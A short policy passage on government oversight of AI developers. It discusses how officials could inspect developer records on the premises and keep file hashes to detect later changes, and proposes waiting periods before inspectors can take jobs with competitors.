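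The EU's rule that officials must delete information they no longer need limits how much a thief can take at any one time, but it also makes old evidence harder to revisit after an accident. Officials could avoid this conflict by leaving most of the evidence with the developer, who would be legally required to preserve it. California already requires developers to preserve the passages they redact. Inspectors could read the records on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions and a hash of each important file, so that officials could detect any later change.

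Officials who leave government would still remember what they had read, and AI companies can pay far more than a government. A law that compels disclosure to officials should therefore also make them wait before working for a competitor. This would protect developers but make the government jobs even harder to fill.
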